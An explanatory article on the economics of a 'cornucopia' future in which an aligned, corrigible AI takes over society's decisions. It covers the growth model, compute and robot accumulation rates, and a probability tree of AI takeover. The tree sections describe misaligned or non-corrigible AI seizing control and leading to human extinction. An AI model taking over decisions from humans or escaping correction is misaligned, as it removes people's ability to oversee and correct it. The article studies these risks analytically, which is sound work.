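# The Cornucopia Scenario: Economic Growth Under a Fully Aligned Transformative AI

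## What is the cornucopia scenario?

The cornucopia scenario is an imagined future in which artificial intelligence does all economically valuable work, takes over society's most important decisions, and uses that power to make human lives as good as possible over the long run. Machines run the economy and build more machines, so output can grow many times faster than it does today. The scenario is named after the horn of plenty, and writers on AI also call it "post-scarcity". The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner gave the idea a mathematical form. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they consider it alongside futures in which AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. The "doom" in the title refers to those futures, and p(doom) is common shorthand for their probability.

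The benefit in the cornucopia scenario is faster economic growth. Growiec and Prettner assume consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans keep the key decisions, based on historical data. If AI takes over, they expect growth to climb towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. With continuous compounding, which their formulas use, 25 years of growth at 1.75% would multiply consumption by about 1.5, compared with about 150 at 20% and about 1,800 at 30%.

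### Where it comes from and what it is for

Growiec came to AI from the theory of long-run growth and had written about the idea before this paper. In the book chapter *Bracing for Artificial General Intelligence*, Growiec (2022) called superhuman AI "the ultimate knife-edge of the human civilization", both a promise of prosperity and a threat to existence. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) described it as a filter, after which civilisation either grows much faster or vanishes.

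Poland's National Science Centre funds the research through a grant titled *Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?* The grant summary defines cornucopia as "almost unlimited prosperity and the prospect of conquering space", provided that the AI's goals match humanity's long-term well-being. The paper defines its good outcome more narrowly, as consumption and survival, and its model does not include space. Growiec and Prettner (2025) released the first version in March 2025 and revised it in April 2026. The journal *Economic Modelling* published the article in 2026.

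The two economists ask what a society should choose when fast growth comes with a risk of extinction, and they do not predict which future will arrive. They measure the losses from failure against cornucopia, where nothing fails. They model most of the paper's bad outcomes by changing part of the cornucopia model, such as the good that the AI maximises or the chance that humans survive. Growiec's own expectations are much darker than this scenario. In the 2024 article, Growiec argued that extinction was the default outcome of business as usual, because firms have overwhelming incentives to build advanced AI and its goals are unlikely to match human flourishing. Growiec's September 2026 story, "Living in 2040: What Success Looks Like", is about a future without superintelligence.

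The cornucopia scenario is a benchmark that adds faster growth to the world without an AI takeover and assumes this growth has no downsides. The model therefore ranks cornucopia above that world under every setting where the two are comparable. This ranking follows from the assumption, so it is not evidence about whether anyone could reach such a future or whether consumption is a good measure of one.

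### The concepts it rests on

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that machines could replace human labour entirely. Growiec and Prettner's definition is somewhat more demanding than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or surpasses human thinking across a wide range of tasks. A system that could not run a building site might count as AGI but not as TAI. TAI only makes full automation possible, and somebody still has to put it into effect. Automation is full when no essential task needs a human and partial when at least one does, and this difference governs how fast the economy can grow.

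A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In the simplest one that yields growth from capital alone, Y = aK, output Y equals the stock of capital K multiplied by a constant a, the output that each unit of capital yields. Capital here covers machines of every kind, computers included. A society accumulates it by consuming less than it produces:

dK/dt = Y − C − δK

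C is consumption and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. An economy with 100 units of capital that produces 40, consumes 20 and loses 5 to wear ends the year with 115. The number of human brains per person does not increase in this way, so growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the thinking.

Growiec and Prettner divide inputs into hardware, everything that performs physical action (muscle, ordinary machines, computers, robots), and software, everything that supplies instructions (human thinking and digital programs, including AI). Programmable hardware is machines that can run code, chiefly computer chips and robots. The chips and the systems built on them are usually called compute.

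The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. An example shows why this threshold matters. Suppose that one unit of human work and one unit of machine work, with equal weights in a standard constant-elasticity production function, together yield one unit of output. Machine work then rises to 100 units while human work stays the same. With σ = 0.5, output rises to 1.98 and can never exceed 2, however much machine work is added, because human work limits production. With σ = 2, output rises to about 30 and has no ceiling. In the seminar talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Growiec (2026) treated hardware and software as complements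 throughout, since an action needs both a body and instructions; full automation changes only the relation between human and digital thinking, which become substitutes.

To compare possible futures, economists imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who chooses saving and consumption to maximise a society's total welfare, the sum of utility, u(C), over all future time. That sum depends partly on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows. The sum also depends on the discount rate, ρ, the yearly rate at which later utility loses weight. At 3% a year, a unit of utility fifty years away counts for 22% of a unit today. At 0.2%, the lowest rate that Growiec and Prettner try, it counts for 90%.

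In cornucopia the AI does the planner's job. It chooses the path of consumption that maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) dt, from t = 0 (the takeover) to infinity,

subject to the rule for capital above. The expression contains no term for the risk that humanity dies out, because the scenario sets that risk to zero.

Two conditions, alignment and corrigibility, keep it at zero. Alignment means that the AI's goals agree with the long-run flourishing of humanity or, in economists' terms, that its objective is fully compatible with the planner's. Growiec and Prettner use corrigibility to mean the AI's readiness to correct its goals as new facts emerge while keeping them from being corrupted. Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually describes an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. After a takeover people can do neither, so the AI has to correct itself. If rapid growth turned out, decades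 in, to be wrecking the climate, a corrigible AI would revise its objective and change course, while an AI with fixed goals would carry on, even if those goals had suited humanity well at the start.

### The tree of outcomes

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures as a tree with four forks, and give each fork a probability.

The first split is whether TAI arrives within some period T, which has probability p1. If it does not, the world continues much as before, with no existential risk from AI and a small to moderate rise in growth from narrower applications. The value of p1 depends heavily on T. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts that place TAI anywhere between 2027 and 2047, so one forecaster could hold a low p1 for the next five years and a high one for the next thirty.

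If TAI arrives, it takes over with probability p2. A takeover means that AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. It need not involve force, since people may hand over those decisions themselves to cut costs or keep up with competitors. If there is no takeover, the economy grows faster than it would without TAI, but slow human decisions prevent explosive growth. The tree assigns this branch zero existential risk from AI. This is generous because the focus on takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, an omission Growiec and Prettner acknowledge.

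After a takeover, the AI is misaligned with probability p3. Misalignment leads to doom even without malice, because the AI would want energy and materials that people also need, and it would decide who gets them. If the AI is aligned at first, it is non-corrigible with probability p4. In that case, doom comes later, when its fixed goals no longer match human welfare. The paper divides these failures into five modes. Only an AI that is both aligned and corrigible leads to cornucopia.

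Each probability is conditional on the forks above it, so the chance of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(cornucopia) = p1 · p2 · (1 − p3) · (1 − p4)

p(doom) = p1 · p2 · p3 + p1 · p2 · (1 − p3) · p4

The first term of p(doom) covers an AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers an AI that is aligned at first but cannot correct itself. The probabilities of cornucopia and doom add up to p1 · p2, the probability of a takeover, so every takeover ends in one or the other. The tree has no separate branch for a partly aligned AI that leaves most people comfortable and some badly off.

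Growiec and Prettner compare several combinations of the four probabilities with public p(doom) estimates, including those of Elon Musk and Yann LeCun. They chose the combinations as numerical illustrations and do not attribute them to these people. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 20% has not estimated p3. Three of the combinations give the following results.

| p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | No TAI | TAI without takeover | Doom | Cornucopia |
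|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 15.2% | 64.8% |

The three rows have similar values of p(doom) (19%, 20% and 15% after rounding), but the chance of cornucopia is more than ten times as high in the last row as in the first. In the first row, p(doom) is moderate because no takeover happens three times out of four, though a takeover ends badly 75% of the time. In the last row, a takeover is likely and ends well 81% of the time. Two people with these views could give almost the same p(doom) and disagree completely about whether to build transformative AI.

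The formulas also show two ways to lower p(doom). The first is to make a takeover less likely, which lowers the probability of cornucopia in the same proportion. In the last row, cutting p2 from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers doom from 15.2% to 5.7% and cornucopia from 64.8% to 24.3%. The second is to make the AI safer if it does take over, which adds to cornucopia all the probability it removes from doom. In the middle row, halving both p3 and p4 lowers doom from 19.5% to 10.9% and raises cornucopia from 10.5% to 19.1%.

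## Why would output come to depend on machines alone?

In the cornucopia model, output depends only on capital: Y = aK. In real economies, production has always needed people, and standard growth theory attributes long-run growth to new ideas that make workers more productive. The argument for leaving people out comes from a theory of production that Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) set out in *Hardware and Software* and fitted to American data. Growiec (2019) proposed an earlier version in *The Hardware–Software Model*.

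### What production needs

The theory starts from the division of inputs into hardware, X, and software, S. Hardware uses energy, and software is information: a bakery needs ovens and something to knead the dough, and it also needs a recipe. Output is

Y = F(X, S)

Output is zero if either input is missing, and doubling both doubles output. Written out in full, the inputs are

X = ζN + K

S = A(hN + ψχK)

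| Symbol | Meaning | How far it can grow |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of workers | With the population |
| ζ | Physical labour per worker, in units of machine work | Up to the limits of the body |
| K | Physical capital: ordinary machines, robots and computers | Without limit, even per person |
| χ | Share of compute in physical capital | At most 1 |
| h | Average skill of a worker | Up to the limits of the brain and the lifespan |
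| ψ | Algorithmic skill: how well programs carry out the known instructions | Up to the best possible code |
| A | Technology: the stock of known instructions | Without limit |

Computers enter the model twice, as machines that use energy and as the place where code runs. People also enter twice, through their physical work (ζN) and their mental work (AhN). AI appears as a rise in ψ rather than as a separate symbol, because Growiec and colleagues regard it as a second wave of the digital revolution.

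People and machines are substitutes within hardware. A porter or a forklift can move the same crate. They are also substitutes within software, which means instructions. If a program and an accountant produce the same figures, a firm can use either. Know-how is software even in manual work. When a plumber fits a pipe, the force is hardware and the skill is software, so a robot that is strong enough but too clumsy lacks software.

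Hardware and software replace each other much less easily. A delivery firm can make up for bad route planning by running more vans, but it can't deliver parcels without vans, however good its planning. Growiec and colleagues therefore treat the two as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The van example supports only the weaker claim that production needs both, which would also be true if the elasticity were exactly 1. In that case, though, better software could raise the output of a fixed fleet without limit. An elasticity below 1 is a further assumption, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

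Growiec and colleagues distinguish mechanisation, in which machines replace muscle, from automation, in which programs replace human thinking. Mechanisation took off around 1800 and automation around 1980. When machines displaced workers from heavy labour, those workers found jobs that required thought, because more machines raised the demand for instructions. Growiec and colleagues argue that this history contains no evidence about what happens when machines take over the thinking. They therefore see false comfort in the common argument that it gives us reason to expect new jobs after AI.

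The framework also makes generous assumptions. It leaves out energy, raw materials and data, as if they were always cheap and plentiful. It ignores the intellectual property rights that can stop firms from copying software, and it assumes that it is physically possible for a machine to do any thinking task.

### Why better ideas are not enough

The earlier example of human and machine work, with an elasticity of 0.5, applies equally to hardware and software. Its formula is

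Y = 2XS / (X + S)

With hardware fixed at X = 1, output cannot exceed 2, however much software is added. Doubling the hardware raises that limit to 4 and, with software at S = 100, raises output from 1.98 to 3.92.

Better ideas raise A, which multiplies only software, so ideas alone cannot raise output past this ceiling. Growiec and colleagues interpret pre-industrial history in these terms. A farming economy's hardware was muscle and a roughly fixed amount of land. Even perfect knowledge could not have raised its output per worker beyond a certain level, because nobody had engines to apply it. Once people could build engines, hardware grew quickly, thinking became the scarce input and the pay for it rose. The framework does not explain why engines or computers appeared when they did, as Growiec and colleagues acknowledge, so this history illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

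The ceiling matters only because the framework treats all technical progress as progress in software. Growiec and colleagues reason that a new technology is a piece of information, such as a design or a procedure, which any number of people can use at once. They treat physical work as varying only in quantity, so a more precise tool counts as better instructions, and a lorry that carries twice the load counts as more capital. Physics also rules out endless gains in efficiency. The energy that computers need for a given calculation has halved about every year and a half for sixty years, but Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum.

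Under this convention, a faster chip counts as a larger K, even when the whole improvement came from a researcher's idea. The claim that ideas alone cannot sustain growth therefore covers only ideas that people can apply without building new machines. Research into chip design could remain essential even if Y = aK, but the accounts would record its results as hardware.

Without the convention, growth would not settle at a steady rate. If technical progress makes hardware ever more productive, full automation leads to explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising (Growiec, 2025, *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*).

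### How output becomes proportional to capital

Y = aK emerges when machines become very numerous relative to people. The starting point is the full function:

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

Human thinking grows with the population, because nobody can copy a brain. Anyone who holds a program can copy it at almost no cost onto every available chip, so digital software grows in proportion to compute, χK. As K rises relative to N, the human terms ζN and hN become negligible, which leaves

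Y ≈ F(K, AψχK)

Both inputs are now multiples of K. Since doubling both inputs doubles output, K can move outside the brackets:

Y ≈ K · F(1, Aψχ)

F(1, Aψχ) is the output of a single unit of hardware with Aψχ units of software. In the worked example it is 1 with one unit of software, 1.82 with ten and 1.98 with a hundred. As technology improves, it approaches a ceiling, which is the constant a:

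Y ≈ aK

In the example a is 2. Better technology raises output per machine until it nears the ceiling. After that, only more machines raise output. If society saves a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at s·a − δ. The earlier example of an economy with 100 units of capital had a = 0.4, s = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, which gives growth of 15% a year.

Under partial automation, this derivation fails at the first step. If some essential thinking still needs a person, human thinking and digital software are complements, and hN never becomes negligible. Growiec and Prettner show that output then approaches F(K, γAhN), where γ is a constant (leaving out a scaling factor on K). The supply of human thinking therefore limits how much extra computing power can add to output.

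The table compares two imaginary economies with the same people and machines. Human thinking is worth 10 units, and each unit of capital runs programs worth 0.1. Both economies combine hardware and software with the formula above. Human and digital thinking add together under full automation, but under partial automation they combine through that same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Capital | Digital thinking | Output, full automation | Output, partial automation |
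|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 33.3 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 198 | 35.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,835 | 39.5 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 18,198 | 39.95 |

A thousandfold increase in capital multiplies output by about 546 under full automation and by 2.2 under partial automation. Output under partial automation can never exceed 40, though doubling A would raise that limit to 80. As long as people remain essential, growth depends on ideas that make their thinking more productive.

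### One step that needs a person

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) explains the difference between these two economies by dividing a task into steps. People and machines are substitutes within each step, but the steps are complements because the task needs all of them.

Suppose a publisher produces translated books, and each page takes a person one hour to translate and one hour to edit. Ten people can finish five pages an hour. The publisher then buys machines that can translate but not edit. When the machines translate four pages an hour, three people translate, seven edit, and output is seven pages an hour. At this stage, an extra worker and an extra page of machine capacity each add half a page, so people and machines are perfect substitutes. Once the machines translate ten pages an hour, all ten people edit and further translation capacity adds nothing, so people and machines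 have become complements. If the machines could also edit at the same speed, every extra unit of capacity would again add half a page, no matter how much capacity the publisher already had.

Growiec's algebra allows for less rigid steps and gives the same pattern. If only people can do one of the steps, output per worker has a firm upper limit unless human work becomes more productive. If machines can do every step, output grows as fast as machine capacity, even if the population and its skills don't grow. When machines are better at one step than at another, the economy passes through a middle phase on the way to full automation, in which machines do one step and people do the other. During that phase, machines and people are complements. The model therefore predicts complementarity in today's data whether full automation is on its way or never comes.

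Growiec's main illustration is photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012 for about a billion dollars. Growiec attributes the contrast to full automation, because Instagram lets people share pictures without any human work on its side. The comparison is loose, since users take the pictures and other firms' workers make the phones. Growiec's other example, Amazon, depends on warehouse staff and drivers. Instagram and Amazon show how disruptive automating most of a service can be, but neither is an example of an industry that runs without people.

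Research is also a form of production, with its own hardware and software. Growiec and Prettner report that fully automating either production or research would be enough for a growth explosion. If machines did all the research, the stock of ideas would grow along with the machines, and those ideas would multiply the contribution of any human thinking that production still needed.

Long-run growth can also follow the same formula whether automation is full, partial or absent. This happens in a model from Growiec's 2025 slides, in which scientists use machines and past discoveries make new ones easier. Ideas accumulate faster than machines and make human thinking so productive that it is no longer scarce, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. Whether human thinking holds back growth therefore depends partly on how much past discoveries help with new ones, which economists still dispute.

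### What the American data show

Growiec and colleagues fitted the framework to the United States from 1968 to 2019. They used ratings of almost a thousand occupations to divide working hours into manual and cognitive work. For capital, they counted buildings entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as software. They divided other equipment according to who uses it, assuming that the more manual a job is, the more hardware its tools contain. The split of working hours does not quite match the theory, in which a worker's skill is software. The ratings for manual work include dexterity and spatial orientation, so these skills count as hardware in the data.

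Hardware grew by 1.8% a year over the period and software by 3.5%. Digital software grew fastest, at 4.8%, while human thinking and physical capital each grew by 2.8% and physical labour by 0.8%. Growiec and colleagues weighted each input's growth by its share of output to calculate how much it contributed to GDP growth of 2.71% a year. They repeated the calculation with West German data on how the tasks within each job had changed over time.

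| Source of growth | Main version, percentage points | Share | With changing tasks, percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking | 1.13 | 42% | 1.14 | 42% |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 28% | 1.28 | 47% |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 24% | 0.34 | 12% |
| Physical labour | 0.17 | 6% | −0.11 | −4% |
| Unexplained | 0.02 | 1% | 0.06 | 2% |

Human thinking is the largest source of growth in the main version, but digital software overtakes it once tasks can change. Growiec and colleagues chose the parameters so that the model would roughly reproduce average GDP growth, so the tiny unexplained part is weak evidence of a good fit. One of those parameters is a steady 1.5% annual improvement in technology, which accounts for more than half of the 2.8% growth in human thinking.

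They chose the elasticities in the same way, to match average GDP growth, labour's average share of income (61%) and the extra pay for cognitive work (about 10%). They rejected values that made labour's share or the pay gap vary implausibly. This gave elasticities of 0.83 between hardware and software and 0.36 between human thinking and digital software, with perfect substitution between muscle and machines. Three averages cannot determine the model's seven parameters, so 0.36 is a value that fits the aggregates rather than a measurement of how easily programs replace thought. It rises only slightly, to 0.39, in the version with changing tasks.

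An elasticity of 0.36 makes human thinking and digital software strong complements, but the cornucopia scenario requires them to be substitutes. Under the calibrated formulas, starting from average levels for the period, an unlimited supply of digital programs would raise total software by only 22% if human thinking stayed the same. If hardware also stayed the same, output would rise by about 12%.

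The scenario therefore needs a new regime in which the elasticity is above 1. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a plain-language summary, Growiec (2025) wrote that the two inputs remain complements because some tasks still require human thought, and expected TAI to change this. Growiec and colleagues base this expectation on arguments about the nature of intelligence and on the opinions of AI experts. Their growth data all come from the old regime.

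The elasticity of 0.83 between hardware and software affects how soon Y = aK would become a good approximation. In the worked example, which starts from equal amounts of each, unlimited software could at most double the output of fixed hardware. With the calibrated values, unlimited software could multiply output by about 61, and a hundredfold increase in software would multiply it by 7.8. Even a fully automated economy could therefore gain from better software for a long time before growth depended on the number of machines alone.

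### Earlier models of machine-led growth

Other economists have derived fast, machine-led growth without dividing production into hardware and software. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy in which jobs complement one another, but a computer can replace a person within any job. When computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable. As they get cheaper, they take over most jobs, and the workforce, now mostly machines, can grow as fast as firms build them.

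In Hanson's numerical example, the population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The economy grows by 4.3% a year before machines can replace workers and by 45% afterwards, which doubles output every 18 months. Growth jumps because the weight of computers in production rises from 0.02, where cheaper computers matter little, to 0.27 once machines also supply the labour. Unlike growth under Y = aK, this growth depends on computer prices continuing to fall. If they stopped falling after the transition, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 4.3% again.

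Hanson also tried a version in which some jobs always need a person, perhaps because customers value human service. With a weight of 0.05 for these jobs, output still doubles every 27 months. In Growiec's model, a human-only step eventually stops growth unless human work becomes more productive. Such a step only slows growth in Hanson's model, because his function has an elasticity of exactly 1, which means a scarce input becomes more valuable but never caps output.

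Hanson cited a projection from historical trends to show that such growth rates were not absurd. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

*A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth* (Prettner, 2017) came closer to Y = aK. It added automation capital, such as robots, to a standard model of saving and investment. Automation capital replaces workers perfectly, whereas traditional capital does so only imperfectly. Growth can then continue for ever without technological progress. In this model, faster population growth lowers the long-run growth rate, and automation explains about 14% of the decline in labour's share of American income.

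Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, argued that a flaw invalidates Prettner's main findings. Savers hold robots and traditional machines only as ways to store wealth, so both must earn the same return. This requirement constrains how savers divide their money between the two, but Prettner instead looked for the division that maximises growth.

Growth can still be perpetual with this correction. Suppose that output is the square root of the product of traditional capital and the sum of workers and robots. For traditional capital and robots to earn equal returns, traditional capital must equal workers plus robots, so output equals half of all capital plus half the number of workers. As capital grows, the workers' part becomes negligible, and output approaches Y = aK with a = 0.5.

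Growth through capital alone does not require robots to be perfect replacements for people, but an elasticity of substitution just above 1 may not be enough. Growiec and Prettner note that the threshold can be higher, depending on the other parameters. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights for people and machines, each unit of capital eventually yields 0.25 units of output. A society that saves 20% of its output would then add 5% to its capital each year. If 5% of its machines also wore out each year, growth would eventually stop.

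## How fast can compute and robots accumulate?

Under Y = aK, a fully automated economy grows as fast as its stock of machines, at the rate s·a − δ, where s is the saving rate, a is output per machine and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Nobody can measure these for an economy that runs without workers, so Growiec and Prettner base their growth rate of 20% to 30% a year on the history of computing, and attribute it to Moore's Law. They repeat their welfare calculations for rates between 5% and 40%, which they consider the whole plausible range.

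The table shows how much the choice of rate matters, again with continuous compounding.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Increase over ten years | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9 years | 1.6 times | 92 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 2.7 times | 46 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 7.4 times | 23 years |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 20 times | 15 years |
| 40% | 1.7 years | 55 times | 12 years |

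At 1.75%, the rate they assume for an economy that humans still run, doubling takes 40 years.

### What Moore's Law measures

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. Strictly, Moore's law is only about the number of components on a single chip, not how many chips the world owns or what they cost. Many writers use the name more loosely for the rapid growth of computing in general.

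Growiec and Prettner use it in the loose sense. In earlier work, Growiec and colleagues took the 20% to 30% figure from a 2011 study by Hilbert and López of the world's capacity to handle information. The growth rates they quote from this study are 23% a year for stored information, 28% for two-way telecommunication and 58% for general-purpose computing, so the range fits storage and telecommunication but not computing. Computing grew about twice as fast and doubled every 18 months, whereas Growiec and colleagues give a doubling time of two to three years. If compute sets the pace of growth, the study implies a rate above the top of the simulated range.

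### Four growth rates

People who talk about the growth of compute may mean several different things, and the numbers are far apart.

Computing power per dollar is the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the inflation-adjusted purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the figure for AI chips rises by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. The average buyer gets less performance per dollar than the best chip on the market offers, because most spending goes to Nvidia, which charges high margins. Since the measure tracks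 price, it could keep rising even if nobody bought any chips and the stock of machines shrank.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, meaning the computing power of all the chips that people own, tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. A longer series from Epoch AI shows that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that buyers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

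Counting chips would understate this growth. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a single model, grows fivefold a year for the leading language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It can grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute because the leading companies can take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold over 80% within five years. After that, their compute could hardly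 grow faster than the world's stock.

The fourth quantity is the real value of all capital, including office blocks, lorries, power lines and computers. In Growiec and colleagues' data, physical capital in the United States grew by 2.8% a year from 1968 to 2019.

The last column of the table converts these figures to continuous rates so they can be compared with the rates in the model. Epoch AI uses the lower figure for computing power per dollar in its estimate of the world's stock.

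| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time | Continuous yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 30–49% a year | 1.7–2.6 years | 26–40% |
| World stock of AI compute | Tripled in 2025 | 7.6 months | 110% |
| Training compute of leading language models | Fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 161% |
| US physical capital, 1968–2019 | 2.8% a year | 25 years | 2.8% |

In Y = aK, K is the real quantity of all capital. Growiec and Prettner estimate its future growth from the growth of compute, assuming that general-purpose compute and robots will eventually determine how fast everything else grows. They exclude training compute. Only computing power per dollar has grown at a rate within their simulated range, but it measures price rather than quantity. The stock of AI chips has grown much faster than that range, and the total capital stock much more slowly.

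### How long the chip boom can last

The total computing power of chips sold grows because buyers spend more each year and each dollar buys more of it. The companies that run the largest data centres have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and they indicated similar growth for 2026. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar gives 2.5, which matches the measured growth in quarterly sales.

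The first source, growth in spending, has to weaken soon. Epoch AI expects global capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year and world output did not change, it would exceed world output in about nine years. Financing is already a constraint. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point, the companies have to draw on reserves or raise outside money. Epoch AI concludes that compute can keep growing at its recent pace only if AI starts to dramatically speed up the whole economy.

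If spending stayed level, better chips would still raise the computing power that buyers add each year by 30% to 49%, and growth in the total stock would fall towards the same rate. Growth of 20% to 30% therefore looks modest for compute alone. Growiec and Prettner's scenario doesn't depend on the current boom continuing, but the rest of the capital stock would have to grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

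### The rest of the capital stock

Computers make up only a small part of physical capital, so their fast growth adds little to the total. Computing capacity grew by 58% a year during much of the period in which American physical capital grew by 2.8% a year. Similarly, if programmable hardware grew by 30% a year and all other capital by 2.8%, total capital would grow only slightly faster than 2.8% while hardware remained a small share of it.

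| Share of programmable hardware in capital | Growth of all capital |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 27.3% |

Programmable hardware's share of all capital rises because it grows faster than other capital. Starting from 1%, the share would reach 50% after 17 years and 90% after 25. Compute and robots could therefore raise the growth rate of all capital to the rate in the paper after about two decades.

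This calculation treats machines as interchangeable, as does the model when it adds them all into a single K, so enough extra chips can make up for missing lorries. In practice, a data centre needs a building and a power supply, and its instructions are of little use for moving goods without machines to carry them. Suppose instead that chips and other machines are complements, combined by the same formula as hardware and software in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5. If chips grew at 30% a year and other machines at 2.8%, after 20 years there would be 403 times as many chips but only 1.75 times as many other machines. Output would be 3.5 times as high, but more chips would add almost nothing to it, and its growth would have fallen to about 2.8% a year.

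Output therefore grows as fast as chips only if programmable hardware comes to make up most capital and takes over most of the work capital does, or if factories, power plants and robots grow as fast as the chips. Growiec and Prettner assume that the energy and other hardware chips depend on are always sufficient, which removes this bottleneck from their model.

A capital stock made up mostly of computers also wears out faster. Growiec and colleagues use depreciation rates of 31.5% a year for computers and 2.6% for buildings. To grow 30% in a year, a stock of computers needs investment equal to 61.5% of its size, compared with 32.6% for a stock of buildings. Robots probably fall in between.

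However, the historical rate of 2.8% comes from an economy in which machines still needed people, not from a physical limit. Building machines much faster would have left many of them underused. If machines didn't need workers, the limit would be how quickly machines can build more machines.

### Machines that build machines

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, describes an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots replace human guidance and manual labour. Machines would then extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build factories and power plants, including the plants that make chips for more AI. This industrial base could double repeatedly without running short of workers.

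MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate for factories on construction times. A new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, excluding permit delays, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. They assume that automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and that three quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The stock then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years. This is a continuous rate of 28% a year, which is within Growiec and Prettner's range, although the calculation doesn't use Moore's Law.

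MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a toy example, and the result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Time for factories to build their own number | Share of factories building factories | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 56% | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 75% | 28% | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 20% | 3.4 years |
| 3 years | 50% | 14% | 5.1 years |
| 3 years | 25% | 7% | 9.3 years |

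None of these rates allows for wear, which would reduce them further. Factory construction time also understates how long a whole industrial base would take to copy itself. Tesla could finish a factory in ten months because steelworks, toolmakers and power stations already existed and had spare capacity. If all industry doubles at once, the suppliers and the mines that supply them have to double too, and whichever expands most slowly would limit the overall rate.

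A second estimate compares what a robot would earn with what it would cost. A robot can work almost around the clock, which is about five times the hours of an employee. If the employee earns $50,000 a year, the robot does work worth $250,000 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the price of a good humanoid robot at about $100,000 and its running costs, including wear, at $25,000 a year. The robot would therefore pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double every six months, and outside investment could make it grow faster.

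This return can last only while labour is scarce, since robots' work loses value as robots become plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the market would eventually saturate. If the value of a robot's yearly work fell to $50,000 and its costs stayed the same, the robot would take four years to pay for itself, a return of 25% a year. The high return is therefore better evidence of how fast a robot boom could start than of the rate an automated economy would settle at. It also depends on the robot being able to do the job. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they noted rapid improvement.

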